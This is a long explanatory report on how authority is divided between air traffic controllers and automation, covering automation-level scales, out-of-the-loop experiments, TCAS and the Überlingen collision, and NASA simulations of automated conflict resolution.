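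Levels are also little help in deciding which person the software should deal with. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation, and whether those exchanges should be open to everyone. They found no useful guidance in research on levels.

SESAR Level 2 requires a human to validate the solution but doesn't specify which one, and this matters in a sector with two controllers. If both can accept a proposed clearance, one may accept it while the other is arranging something different by telephone. If only the radar controller can accept it, the second controller needs to see the proposal early enough to object.

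The critics disagree about how to describe a better arrangement. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines that can take part in teamwork, whereas Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates. In *Enough Fluff* (2022), Kaliardos, an FAA staff member, warns that terms such as "mutual trust" are too vague to use when approving a design. The FAA won't accept "situation awareness" alone as a display's purpose, for example, and expects the applicant to explain what awareness the display provides. For a control centre, "teamwork" would likewise have to become specific requirements, such as showing both controllers a planned climb 60 seconds before sending it.

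### What the defenders reply

Much of this debate took place in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which opened with an article by David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop one of the level scales. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he acknowledged, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". Kaber wanted to improve the scales by adding detail about how people respond at each level.

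In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber recommended using levels mainly at the concept stage, when designers compare ways to divide the work, and then using other methods to help with the details and testing. According to Kaber, Mica Endsley, a specialist in situation awareness, also found levels useful but thought designers needed a broader model in which the level was one factor among several. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens argued that simplifying the stages-and-levels model in some ways and elaborating it in others could answer some of the concerns.

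Jamieson and Skraaning would consider dropping levels, partly because they think experiments show that levels have little power to predict how people perform in complex work. They describe a 2014 oil-drilling workshop at which a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Sheridan had more modest hopes for any method, and expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

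The best argument for numbered levels is that people need a shared vocabulary. A regulator has to sort applications before examining them, and designers have to discuss a tool before it exists. EASA uses its AI levels, along with the risk of each application, to decide what evidence to ask for. Kaliardos accepts that levels can be useful for research and description, but advises caution about using them to set safety requirements. He explains that when the FAA approves an aircraft design, its specialists examine potentially hundreds of functions in detail and don't use levels.

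The vocabulary works only if people understand it the same way, and the European scales have a mixed record. Planners have matched SESAR Level 2 with two different EASA levels, and the label "EASA Level 2A" doesn't show whether software waits for approval, which matters most to a controller. Numbers may work no better for the public. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* reports that consumers are often confused about what automated vehicles can do, and proposes simply telling people whether they are "driving" or "riding".

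Defenders can also point to scales that rate each function separately, which avoid much of the objection to a single number. One example, the 2012 SESAR taxonomy, also marks where the system starts a sequence of actions. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that adding more scales risks producing a unique description of every system, with no general lessons for designers. That is a serious problem for researchers who want to predict performance, but less so for a centre that has to write a precise description of what its own software may do. A rating for each function still leaves out who must be told and how control is handed over.

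### Rules for each action

The board proposed examining a design from three angles: the people at each level of command, the phases of the mission, and the trade-offs between goals such as efficiency and resilience. In air traffic control, the people would include flow managers and supervisors as well as sector controllers, and the phases would be a flight's entry, crossing and exit. Examining the trade-offs would include looking at what happens to a tightly planned sector when a storm arrives.

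Others have proposed more direct ways to describe how work is shared. Van Tuijn et al. describe "team design patterns", diagrams of roles, responsibilities and coordination. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) has five modes of cooperation that end in full automation. The modes look rather like levels, except that the people and the AI are expected to move between them as they work.

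For a control centre, the critics' objections point towards rules for each action. The table below illustrates what such rules might look like.

| Action | Who may start it | Who may stop it | Who must be told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer a handoff on the planned route | Software or the controller | Either sector's controller, before acceptance | Both sectors' controllers |
| Send a new level in busy traffic | The controller | The controller, or software if the level is unsafe | The second controller, and the first at once if software blocks the message |
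| Send a new level in basic night traffic | Software, if it controls every flight involved | The controller, until the message goes | The controller, before the message goes |
| Release a climb that the controller approved earlier | The controller | The controller or software | The controller, as soon as the climb is no longer safe |
| Return a flight to the controller | Software or the controller | Nobody | The controller, with the reason and the time left to act |

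Under the fourth row, software may not release the climb, a point that the 2025 definition of SESAR Level 2 leaves open. A centre could choose to allow it, but would have to say so explicitly. The rules can also treat actions differently according to their risk, unlike a ban on software starting any action.

Separate rules for each kind of action and traffic condition multiply quickly. With 20 kinds of action and three traffic conditions, a centre would have 60 rows and 180 answers to agree on. No controller could look them up while two jets closed at 16 miles a minute. The centre would have to group the rules into a few packages that controllers could learn, and it might well number the packages. Those numbers would at least refer to a published list of permissions, but the display would still have to show which package applied to each flight.

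## Does starting the action keep controllers able to catch errors?

Reserving some clearances for the controller takes time and reduces capacity. This is justified only if controllers who start an action are more likely to notice when it is wrong. For decades, researchers have tested related ideas by giving people helpful software, making it fail, and measuring how well they cope.

People often cite these experiments in support of human-only initiation, but the results bear on three separate claims.

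| Claim | Comparison that would test it | In the head-on example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated action makes people less aware | Software acts, or a person does | Software sends the climb, and the controller overlooks the third aircraft |
| Automated advice makes people less aware | Software recommends a solution, or offers none | The controller reads "climb the eastbound jet" and stops checking other traffic |
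| Approving each action restores awareness | The same software, with and without an approval step | The controller must press "accept" before the climb goes out |

The case for letting only humans start an action depends mostly on whether approving the action keeps controllers aware enough to catch errors. If automated action makes controllers less aware and pressing "accept" doesn't help, the rule adds a step but little safety. If the automation's advice is what makes them less aware, the rule comes too late, because controllers have already read the recommendation by the time they accept it.

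### The out-of-the-loop problem

Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. A controller with good awareness of the two jets knows that they are at the same level, understands that they are closing, and expects them to lose separation in about seven minutes. Researchers often measure awareness by freezing the simulator, blanking the screens and asking the controller about the traffic.

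The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and readiness in a person who watches automation instead of doing the task. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied it by giving people an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from experts, to help with a navigation task, and then making the system fail. People with lower awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure.

They listed several possible causes, including the complacency and fading skills that the National Research Council later warned about. Another was a change in feedback. A controller who speaks a clearance hears the pilot's reply, including any hesitation, while one who watches software send it may see only a symbol change. The most likely cause of the lost awareness in this experiment was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people took in the system's output without working anything out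 for themselves.

How much control people kept made a large difference to their awareness. They stayed more aware at intermediate levels of control than under full automation, and for years this encouraged designers to aim for the middle of the scale. But a person with intermediate control may choose among options, carry out the software's choice or approve it, and the general finding doesn't show which of these keeps them alert.

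### Failures in simulated air traffic control

*Effects of Automation Types on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance* (Sethumadhavan, 2009) compared automation of the four functions in the Parasuraman model: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting actions and carrying them out. The automation then became unreliable, and participants had to detect an upcoming collision themselves.

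People took significantly longer to detect errors with each of the other three types of automation than with the type that only acquired information. Those with lower awareness did worse, and the statistical analysis suggested that lost awareness explained the slower detection.

This result supports the claim about advice at least as much as the claim about action. Software that analyses traffic or recommends a solution doesn't send anything to an aircraft, so a rule that a human must start every action would have permitted both kinds. Yet both slowed people down.

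General Aviation News (2009) called the participants "controllers", but they were 72 people Sethumadhavan had trained to use a simple simulator. Someone who learns the job with the software switched on may never develop the habit of scanning the whole display. Licensed controllers already have that habit, though years of using a reliable tool could weaken it.

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) describes two experiments with licensed controllers. The controllers worked in a simulation of "free flight", a concept in which pilots choose more of their own routes and share responsibility with controllers. Software warned the controllers of conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment, the software was reliable, and it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload.

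The second experiment tested 20 controllers with an imperfect software aid. They were better at detecting one particular conflict when they worked by hand than when they had the aid. The evidence is weak, because one test of this advantage gave p = 0.14. If the aid made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven. The unreliable condition also always came last, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

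Still, this is the most relevant of the failure experiments because it tested qualified people on their own kind of work. The software only helped to find conflicts, which even SESAR Level 0 permits. If the effect is real, a tool can cause controllers to miss a conflict even if it doesn't start any actions.

### Where the losses begin

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function or took over a later one, such as selecting an action as well as analysing the situation. They found that more automation helped while it worked but hurt more when it failed, a trade-off they called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

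They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and again by their results, then used Kendall's tau to calculate how closely the two orders matched. Tau runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
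| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefits were more consistent than the harm. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, showed no relationship with automation in four and rose in two. Because the correlations use rankings, they don't show how large the losses were, and a two-second delay could produce the same score as a two-minute one.

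The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared tools for analysing information with tools for selecting an action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. The proposed explanation was that people stay aware by choosing actions themselves, an idea the National Research Council had also relied on.

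If the boundary is real, letting only humans start actions may not keep controllers able to catch errors, because software crosses the boundary when it suggests a climb, well before it sends the instruction. On the 2025 SESAR scale, the boundary would fall roughly between Level 0 and Level 1, although a controller at Level 1 still chooses and carries out every action.

However, the figure of −0.90 is based on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments, both run by the same three researchers, measured how people performed after the automation failed. The two correlations were −0.82 and −1.00.

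In one of the two experiments behind the boundary, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervised a simulated process either by hand or with one of three aids that did progressively more of the work. All three aids improved performance while they were working. When participants had to go back to working by hand, only those who had used the most automated aid had problems. This suggests that the problems start beyond the boundary, when software does more than recommend an action.

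An older experiment also suggests that the problem starts at a later step, when software carries out the action. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) gave 30 people a demanding control task and varied who generated the options, selected one and carried it out. Automating the last step helped most while the automation worked, but people recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions. People had higher awareness and a lower workload when software selected the option.

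| Evidence | People tested | When people coped worse with a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sethumadhavan | 72 trained novices | As soon as software analysed the traffic |
| The 2014 meta-analysis | Mostly students | When software began to select actions |
| Manzey and colleagues | Students | With the most automated of three aids |
| Endsley and Kaber | 30 participants | When software carried out actions |

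The tasks were different, so these results may all be correct, but a regulator can't use them to set a single limit on automation in air traffic control. Making controllers start each action looks more promising if the losses begin when software takes over carrying out actions, and much less promising if they begin when it takes over analysis. Even the experiments on carrying out actions don't isolate the effect of who starts an action, because a person can give the command and let software do the rest.

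### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Most of this evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among professionals. They used data from a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, where eight licensed crews followed operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of automated support.

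In each scenario, a relief valve stuck open while the crew were testing the plant's pressure relief system. Further disturbances followed, and the crew needed to close a second valve to stop the plant losing coolant. More automation did not make the crews significantly slower or worse at dealing with the problem, or change their workload. Their measured awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall.

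Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their most important objection was that the failure was in one of the plant's valves rather than in the automation, which helped the crew follow procedures. When the valve stuck, the automation couldn't proceed to its next step, but it didn't recommend anything wrong. Good support might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, just as a good conflict display would help a controller after an aircraft lost an engine.

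This objection matters a great deal for air traffic control. Controllers have a reason to look when software stops and waits, but they get no such warning when it proposes a climb into the path of a third aircraft as though the climb were safe. The nuclear experiment provides little evidence about how well people catch that kind of error.

The reply also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator could rate a valve's position as important without having known at the time whether the valve was open. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators had to keep thinking about it. Their defence is reasonable, but controllers need to know where the aircraft are at each moment, and ratings given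 afterwards can't show whether they knew.

With only eight crews, the study could also easily have missed a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no effect on response time or task performance (p-values of 0.78 and 0.70). The larger dataset makes the result harder to dismiss as bad luck, although it doesn't change what failed.

The crews themselves were less positive. In a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that operators' ratings of how well they worked with the automation and of out-of-the-loop problems varied significantly with the level of automation, and both got worse as it increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to performance, since people may simply dislike an unfamiliar system. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more attention as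 direct evidence on the disputed question. Experienced operators may notice that they are losing track before their results suffer, so a centre would be unwise to ignore such complaints.

The presentation also covered an earlier experiment on automated procedures, in which automation made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or performance after a failure. One table lists the participants as licensed operators, but another slide describes them as mostly engineers. They worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures, so the lack of harm is less surprising.

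In a third study, from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the results for unusually poor performance and asked experts to review the possible cases. They identified 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop, but a closer review did not show the loss of performance they had expected.

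Jamieson and Skraaning concluded from these and similar studies that laboratory findings may not apply to complex professional work. Their comparison included Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiments with controllers, which the 2014 meta-analysis had scored as zero on all six measures. But the experiments had found that a reliable aid improved performance and reduced workload, so the zeros can't mean that the aid had no effect. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that controllers are immune to the trade-off.

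Other nuclear research conflicts with theirs. Tao compared paper procedures with electronic and computer-based ones. People performed better and had less mental workload with the more automated procedures, but their awareness fell. Researchers were still studying the question in 2025, when Schreck, Matthews and colleagues compared two levels of automation in a simulated nuclear emergency.

The evidence from professionals is a good reason not to assume that a result from 72 novices will hold for licensed controllers. But it is weak evidence that controllers will catch bad clearances, because a nuclear crew works together on one plant, while a controller divides attention among many aircraft and may have only a few minutes to act. Wickens and colleagues acknowledged the lack of professionals as a weakness of the meta-analysis and called the question open.

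### Does pressing "accept" help?

Whether an approval step helps controllers catch errors depends partly on how the software fails. If the software proposes a climb into the path of a third aircraft, the controller has a chance to reject it. But if the software never detects the head-on conflict, it displays no proposal to approve, and the jets keep closing unless the controller happens to notice them.

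Both air traffic control experiments mainly tested whether people could find a danger without reliable help from the software. They provide good evidence about how automation affects scanning, but little about approval. A controller who approves forty good clearances an hour might become better at spotting a bad one and worse at noticing a conflict the software has missed.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) is the closest test of keeping a person at the final step. It used a simulated military task to compare manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer found and identified a target but the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Tracking errors were highest under manual control and also differed between the two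 automated conditions.

The experiment supports letting only humans start actions, because the computer did nearly everything else. But a person can respond quickly without recognising that the computer has chosen the wrong target. A pilot releasing one weapon also has a stronger reason to concentrate than a controller approving the fortieth routine climb of the hour. The experiment is therefore better evidence for having humans start rare, serious actions than for requiring controllers to approve every clearance.

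The experiments by Manzey and colleagues are less encouraging. The most automated aid caused the problems with returning to manual work, but participants relied too heavily on all three aids, so leaving them more of the work did not protect them from bad advice. This is evidence against the National Research Council's expectation that controllers would review a recommendation more carefully if they had to carry it out themselves, although no participant had to speak a clearance.

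In a second experiment in the same paper, people came to follow wrong advice in three ways. Some didn't check all the relevant information, some discounted information that contradicted the aid, and some looked at the contradictory information without taking it in.

An approval button does little to address any of these causes. A controller could open the display, look straight at the third aircraft and still press "accept". Recording where controllers look, or how long they wait before clicking, would not prove that they had reviewed the clearance. Better designs might help with particular causes. For example, showing the third aircraft's path next to the proposed climb would make an incomplete check less likely, but would do less for a controller who had already decided to trust the software.

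Experiencing a failure changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable service did. Training could use this by letting controllers see the software make convincing mistakes. The effect also complicates the research, because people tend to miss a system's first failure and do better on later ones. An experiment with ten failures in an afternoon therefore probably makes people look more alert than they would be after six months without a failure.

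*Situation Awareness Prompts*, by Kim, Borst and Mulder of Delft University of Technology, proposes keeping controllers thinking by having them answer questions rather than approve actions. Yes-or-no questions appear in a small window beside the radar screen, with a bar showing the time left to answer and a count of right and wrong answers. A useful question for the head-on jets might be whether the third aircraft will be clear of the higher level by 3:30. The controller has to look at the traffic to answer that, but doesn't have to look at it to press "accept" and agree with the software.

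Such questions also take time, and a badly timed one could distract a controller who is already dealing with a conflict. They would make most sense in quiet periods, when a controller supervising software has little else to do. Unlike approval, they could also help controllers catch conflicts the software missed, by directing attention to aircraft that have triggered no alarm.

### What a direct test would need

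To test approval directly, researchers would give licensed controllers the same traffic and the same software, which would make the same mistake in every run. One group would speak the clearance, a second would click "accept", a third would have 30 seconds to veto it, and a fourth would see it only after the software had sent it. They would count how many controllers in each group caught a dangerous clearance in time. A separate scenario in which the software missed a conflict would show whether approving proposals had made controllers scan less.

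The following figures are invented to show what is at stake. One bad suggestion every 25 working hours, as in the earlier example, comes to 40 in 1,000 hours. If controllers caught 60 percent of these when clicking and 80 percent when speaking, they would miss 16 when clicking and 8 when speaking. Halving the number of dangerous clearances might justify the extra time that speech takes.

An experiment would need many controllers to detect that difference. Each could face only one surprise, because after the first mistake they would be looking for another. With the usual statistical standards, a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, the number needed in each group is roughly:

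7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

Comparing speech with clicking would therefore take about 160 controllers, and testing all four arrangements would take at least 310. Metzger and Parasuraman had 20 in their second experiment. Centres could collect the data gradually by adding one wrong proposal to each controller's regular simulator training, as long as controllers who had done the session didn't tell the others about it.

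## What happens where machines already act or give orders?

Until someone runs such an experiment, some of the most useful evidence comes from functions in which software already starts the action. The onboard collision avoidance system TCAS and automatic handoffs are both in everyday use. NASA has gone further in simulations, where software resolved conflicts at two or three times normal traffic. This evidence shows when people accept a machine's lead and what goes wrong, but it doesn't settle whether a click works as well as speech.

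### How TCAS detects a threat

TCAS works independently of controllers and ground equipment. After a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners with more than 30 seats to carry it, with a final deadline at the end of 1993. Europe began requiring it in 2000.

The FAA's guide to the system explains how it works. TCAS sends out a radio signal, and the transponder on each nearby aircraft replies, normally with its altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives a bearing, and a series of replies shows how fast the aircraft are closing. The computer can then estimate how much time is left:

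time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

It does a similar calculation for height and issues an alert only if the aircraft are converging in both distance and height. It also applies fixed limits on distance and height, because time alone would give too little warning when aircraft approach each other very slowly.

The first alert, a traffic advisory, prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare. The second, a resolution advisory, orders or forbids a vertical manoeuvre. Earlier alerts would give more protection but also more false alarms, so the thresholds vary with altitude. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the traffic advisory comes 48 seconds before closest approach and the resolution advisory 35 seconds before. Just over 1,000 feet above the ground, they come 25 and 15 seconds before.

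For the two head-on jets, which close at 16 miles a minute, the traffic advisory would come at 6:42, when they are 12.8 miles apart. The resolution advisory would follow at 6:55, at 9.3 miles, 16 seconds before they breach the 5-mile minimum. By then, even on the faster estimate of a level change, 74 seconds would have passed since the last moment for a controller to give an instruction in time. TCAS therefore normally acts only after air traffic control has failed to solve the problem in time.

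### How two aircraft agree on a manoeuvre

Each TCAS computer models a climb and a descent and compares the results. It selects a manoeuvre that doesn't take the aircraft through the other's altitude, as long as that provides enough vertical distance. It then sends the other aircraft a restriction based on that selection. If the eastbound jet's computer selects a climb, its message limits the westbound jet's computer to a descent.

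Usually one computer detects the threat slightly earlier, and the other selects a direction compatible with the first one's choice. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Because this rule is fixed, the pilots don't have to negotiate and the computers don't have to determine which choice is better.

The system is designed for pilots who react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. If both crews did this, the head-on jets would reach the target separation for their altitude, 600 feet, about 19 seconds after the advisory, with 16 seconds to spare. If one crew complied and the other flew level, it would take about 31 seconds, with only four to spare. The system can therefore still work if one crew does nothing, but a crew that goes the wrong way can cancel out the other's manoeuvre.

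### How much choice the pilots have

Pilots normally fly the manoeuvre by hand, so a human still starts it, but FAA guidance leaves them little choice. The crew must respond at once unless doing so would endanger the flight, or unless they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear. They must never manoeuvre against the advisory. If it conflicts with a controller's instruction, they follow the advisory and tell the controller as soon as they can.

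Controllers have even less choice. Once they know that a crew is responding to an advisory, they must not issue a contrary instruction, and they are not responsible for separating that aircraft from others until the manoeuvre is over.

The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce critical near-collisions by more than 90 percent, while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened. Pilots took time to accept some of its orders, and they disobeyed most advisories to descend while climbing or to climb while descending. Engineers responded by changing the first advisory in many such encounters to a limit on vertical speed, which reinforced what the pilots probably already meant to do.

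The wording of orders also affected how pilots responded. The spoken order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots climbed or descended faster. Version 7.1 of the software replaced it with "Level off, level off". Pilots must act on such orders within seconds, so the meaning has to be immediately clear.

In 1982 Piedmont Airlines tested a prototype for about 900 flight hours with the displays hidden from the pilots, and in 1987 it tested an improved version for about 1,200 hours with the displays visible. Studies of radar data had suggested that 90 percent of advisories would require an altitude change of less than 300 feet. In service, pilots often climbed or descended much further than that, which disrupted controllers' plans.

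### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* identifies them as Bashkirian Airlines Flight 2937, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and DHL Flight 611, a Boeing 757 freighter. All 71 people on board died: 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev, and the two pilots of the Boeing.

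The accident happened over Germany, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the Swiss control centre in Zurich. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minutes from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings. The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) and are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
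| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment for a normal descent instruction that would preserve separation |
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
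| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on tracks that crossed at right angles. The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew had already begun descending when TCAS ordered a climb. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the order to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

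The controller's second call seemed to confirm this. He also warned the crew of traffic at their two o'clock position, although the Boeing was at ten o'clock. When he saw the Tupolev start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft. Meanwhile, the Boeing's crew were following their own order to descend.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. The initial TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though too late to preserve the required separation, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

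The rules had not made clear whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's manual described following air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and called TCAS an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. ICAO's rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory.

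Four years before the Überlingen collision, the National Research Council recommended looking for failures in which two or more agents who have to coordinate receive contradictory information. The crews and the controller were in that position. The controller didn't know about the advisories, and the Tupolev's crew apparently didn't consider that the Boeing was probably receiving the opposite order.

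### One controller and three aircraft

Two controllers were on duty at the control centre that night, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other had to plan traffic, talk to aircraft and handle an unexpected late arrival at Friedrichshafen airport alone. He moved between two workstations with different radio frequencies and map scales.

Technicians were also changing the computer system. The radar was in a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't know the alert was missing. An audible alert went off at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it. The main telephone lines were off, and a fault in the backup system kept him busy trying to reach Friedrichshafen when he could have been watching the radar.

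The controller had only three aircraft to handle. BFU investigators thought he could have managed them safely in normal conditions. They also thought that on an ordinary quiet night, too little work was a greater risk to a controller's awareness than too much. This matters for plans such as ARGOS, which would start with night traffic, because a centre that also cut its night staff might leave nobody ready to take over.

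The Karlsruhe controllers saw the danger 25 seconds before it was too late for a normal instruction. They phoned Zurich eleven times but couldn't get through. Their rules didn't allow them to act in Zurich's airspace without consulting the responsible controller, so they didn't broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency. The BFU thought they were right, because a broadcast would have confused everyone and probably wouldn't have prevented the collision.

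Their silence shows the drawback of giving one person sole authority. Sole authority prevents contradictory instructions, but it also bars others who see a problem from intervening, even if the person in charge can't see it. It therefore needs a reliable way to reach that person and a rule for what to do when that fails.

### What changed after the accident

In October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller said. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre against one. The FAA's later guidance contains both rules, and ICAO's documents contain similar guidance. *TCAS II version 7.1* lists a regulation the EU adopted in December 2011, which set common procedures for using these systems.

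The BFU also called for at least two controllers to be on active duty in Zurich at all times, an audible alert that continues until a controller acknowledges it, and telephones that automatically switch calls to the backup. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

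The software needed to change as well. Version 7.0 could reverse its orders if one aircraft moved the wrong way, but only after the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost together, so they never met that condition. Engineers had developed a better version of this logic before the accident. EUROCONTROL's analysis found that it would have ordered the Boeing's crew to climb, and would have kept the aircraft apart if they had complied.

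Changing the rules for people was quicker than changing the software. The standard for version 7.1, which included new reversal logic, wasn't approved until June 2008, even though pilots had also manoeuvred against an advisory in a near-collision in Japan in 2001.

There are good reasons for TCAS instructions to override a controller's in the final half-minute. TCAS updates its calculation every second, while the Zurich display refreshed every 12 seconds, during which the two aircraft came about 2.4 miles closer. It also coordinates both aircraft's manoeuvres, whereas the controller had instructed only one crew. These advantages don't extend to a conflict several minutes away, when a controller has time to consider other traffic, storms and what the pilots want.

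The Überlingen collision therefore strongly supports having one clear authority at any moment. It gives little reason to always let humans lead, since the controller noticed the conflict too late, or to always let machines lead, since his instruction would have prevented the collision if the aircraft had not had TCAS.

### Handoffs that software starts

Routine coordination between centres carries much less risk. Computers send a flight's details to the next centre before the flight enters its airspace. On the night of the collision, Zurich's system automatically notified Karlsruhe of the Boeing at 21:21:02, six minutes before the aircraft appeared on the Karlsruhe display. Sending the message didn't change the aircraft's path.

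An automatic handoff adds the offer of control itself. Software starts the process, but the receiving controller can still refuse to complete it.

An automatic message can become outdated after it is sent. About a minute after Zurich's automatic notification, the Zurich controller gave the Boeing a more direct route and never coordinated the change with Karlsruhe. The BFU didn't count this among the causes of the collision, but it shows that controllers shouldn't take an automatic message as proof that both centres have the same plan.

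Controllers also need to be able to talk to each other to correct a mistake. With the telephones out of order, Karlsruhe couldn't warn Zurich about the conflict, and it couldn't have queried a doubtful handoff either. A centre that allows automatic handoffs should therefore decide in advance what the software does when the telephones fail. For example, the software could require controllers to confirm each transfer some other way.

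### NASA's simulations of automated conflict resolution

A controller's main job is to find conflicts minutes ahead and direct aircraft to avoid them, which neither TCAS nor an automatic handoff does. NASA's Ames Research Center tested software for this job in a series of simulations that built on the same idea as Erzberger's Automated Airspace Concept. It wanted to find out how much automation controllers would need to handle the traffic that planners expected in the long term.

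Conflicts increase faster than the number of aircraft, because any two aircraft can conflict. Fifteen aircraft in a sector make 105 possible pairs, 30 make 435 and 45 make 990. Most pairs never come close, but when traffic triples, a controller still has roughly nine times as many to consider.

The first tests, in August 2007, used one, two and three times the normal traffic density. Software detected the conflicts. In the most manual condition, participants used a planning tool to try out a new route before choosing it, and in the most automated one, software resolved the conflicts by itself. Homola (2008) reports that only four of the nine participants were retired controllers and the other five were students who knew about aviation. *Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance for NextGen* (Prevot, Homola and Mercer, 2008) also describes tests at these three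 densities.

Another simulation compared several arrangements, ranging from close to current practice to almost full automation. The most automated one performed best overall. It safely handled twice the existing peak capacity, and controllers rated it highly acceptable. But sectors were not safe throughout the simulation, and some aircraft lost separation.

*A Controller-in-the Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) examines how to divide the work between controllers and software. The software handled early and urgent conflicts and alerted the controller to those it deferred. The controller monitored the software and stepped in only for exceptions, which is close to SESAR Level 3 in the 2025 edition. The simulation covered two traffic densities, with and without set arrival times. Controllers' workload still increased with heavier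 demands, even though they managed only the exceptions.

Over four afternoons in early 2010, NASA ran a more realistic control room simulation with fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors (Prevot, *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, 2011). Aircraft had to avoid storms and meet arrival times as well as stay separated. More of them flew into storm cells when tight schedules coincided with growing storms.

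That result shows that separation alone is an incomplete measure of such software. Aircraft can stay 5 miles apart and still fly into dangerous weather. A tool that handles each task well on its own may have no acceptable route to offer when a storm closes one and a schedule rules out another. A controller who steps in then has to solve the problem the software could not, probably for several flights at once.

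*Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance* (Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, 2011) describes the tools for combining these tasks. After the 2010 simulation, the team improved its technology and procedures and began testing them again with the same scenarios. The team concluded that, with further refinement, automation could routinely handle traffic levels that are unachievable today.

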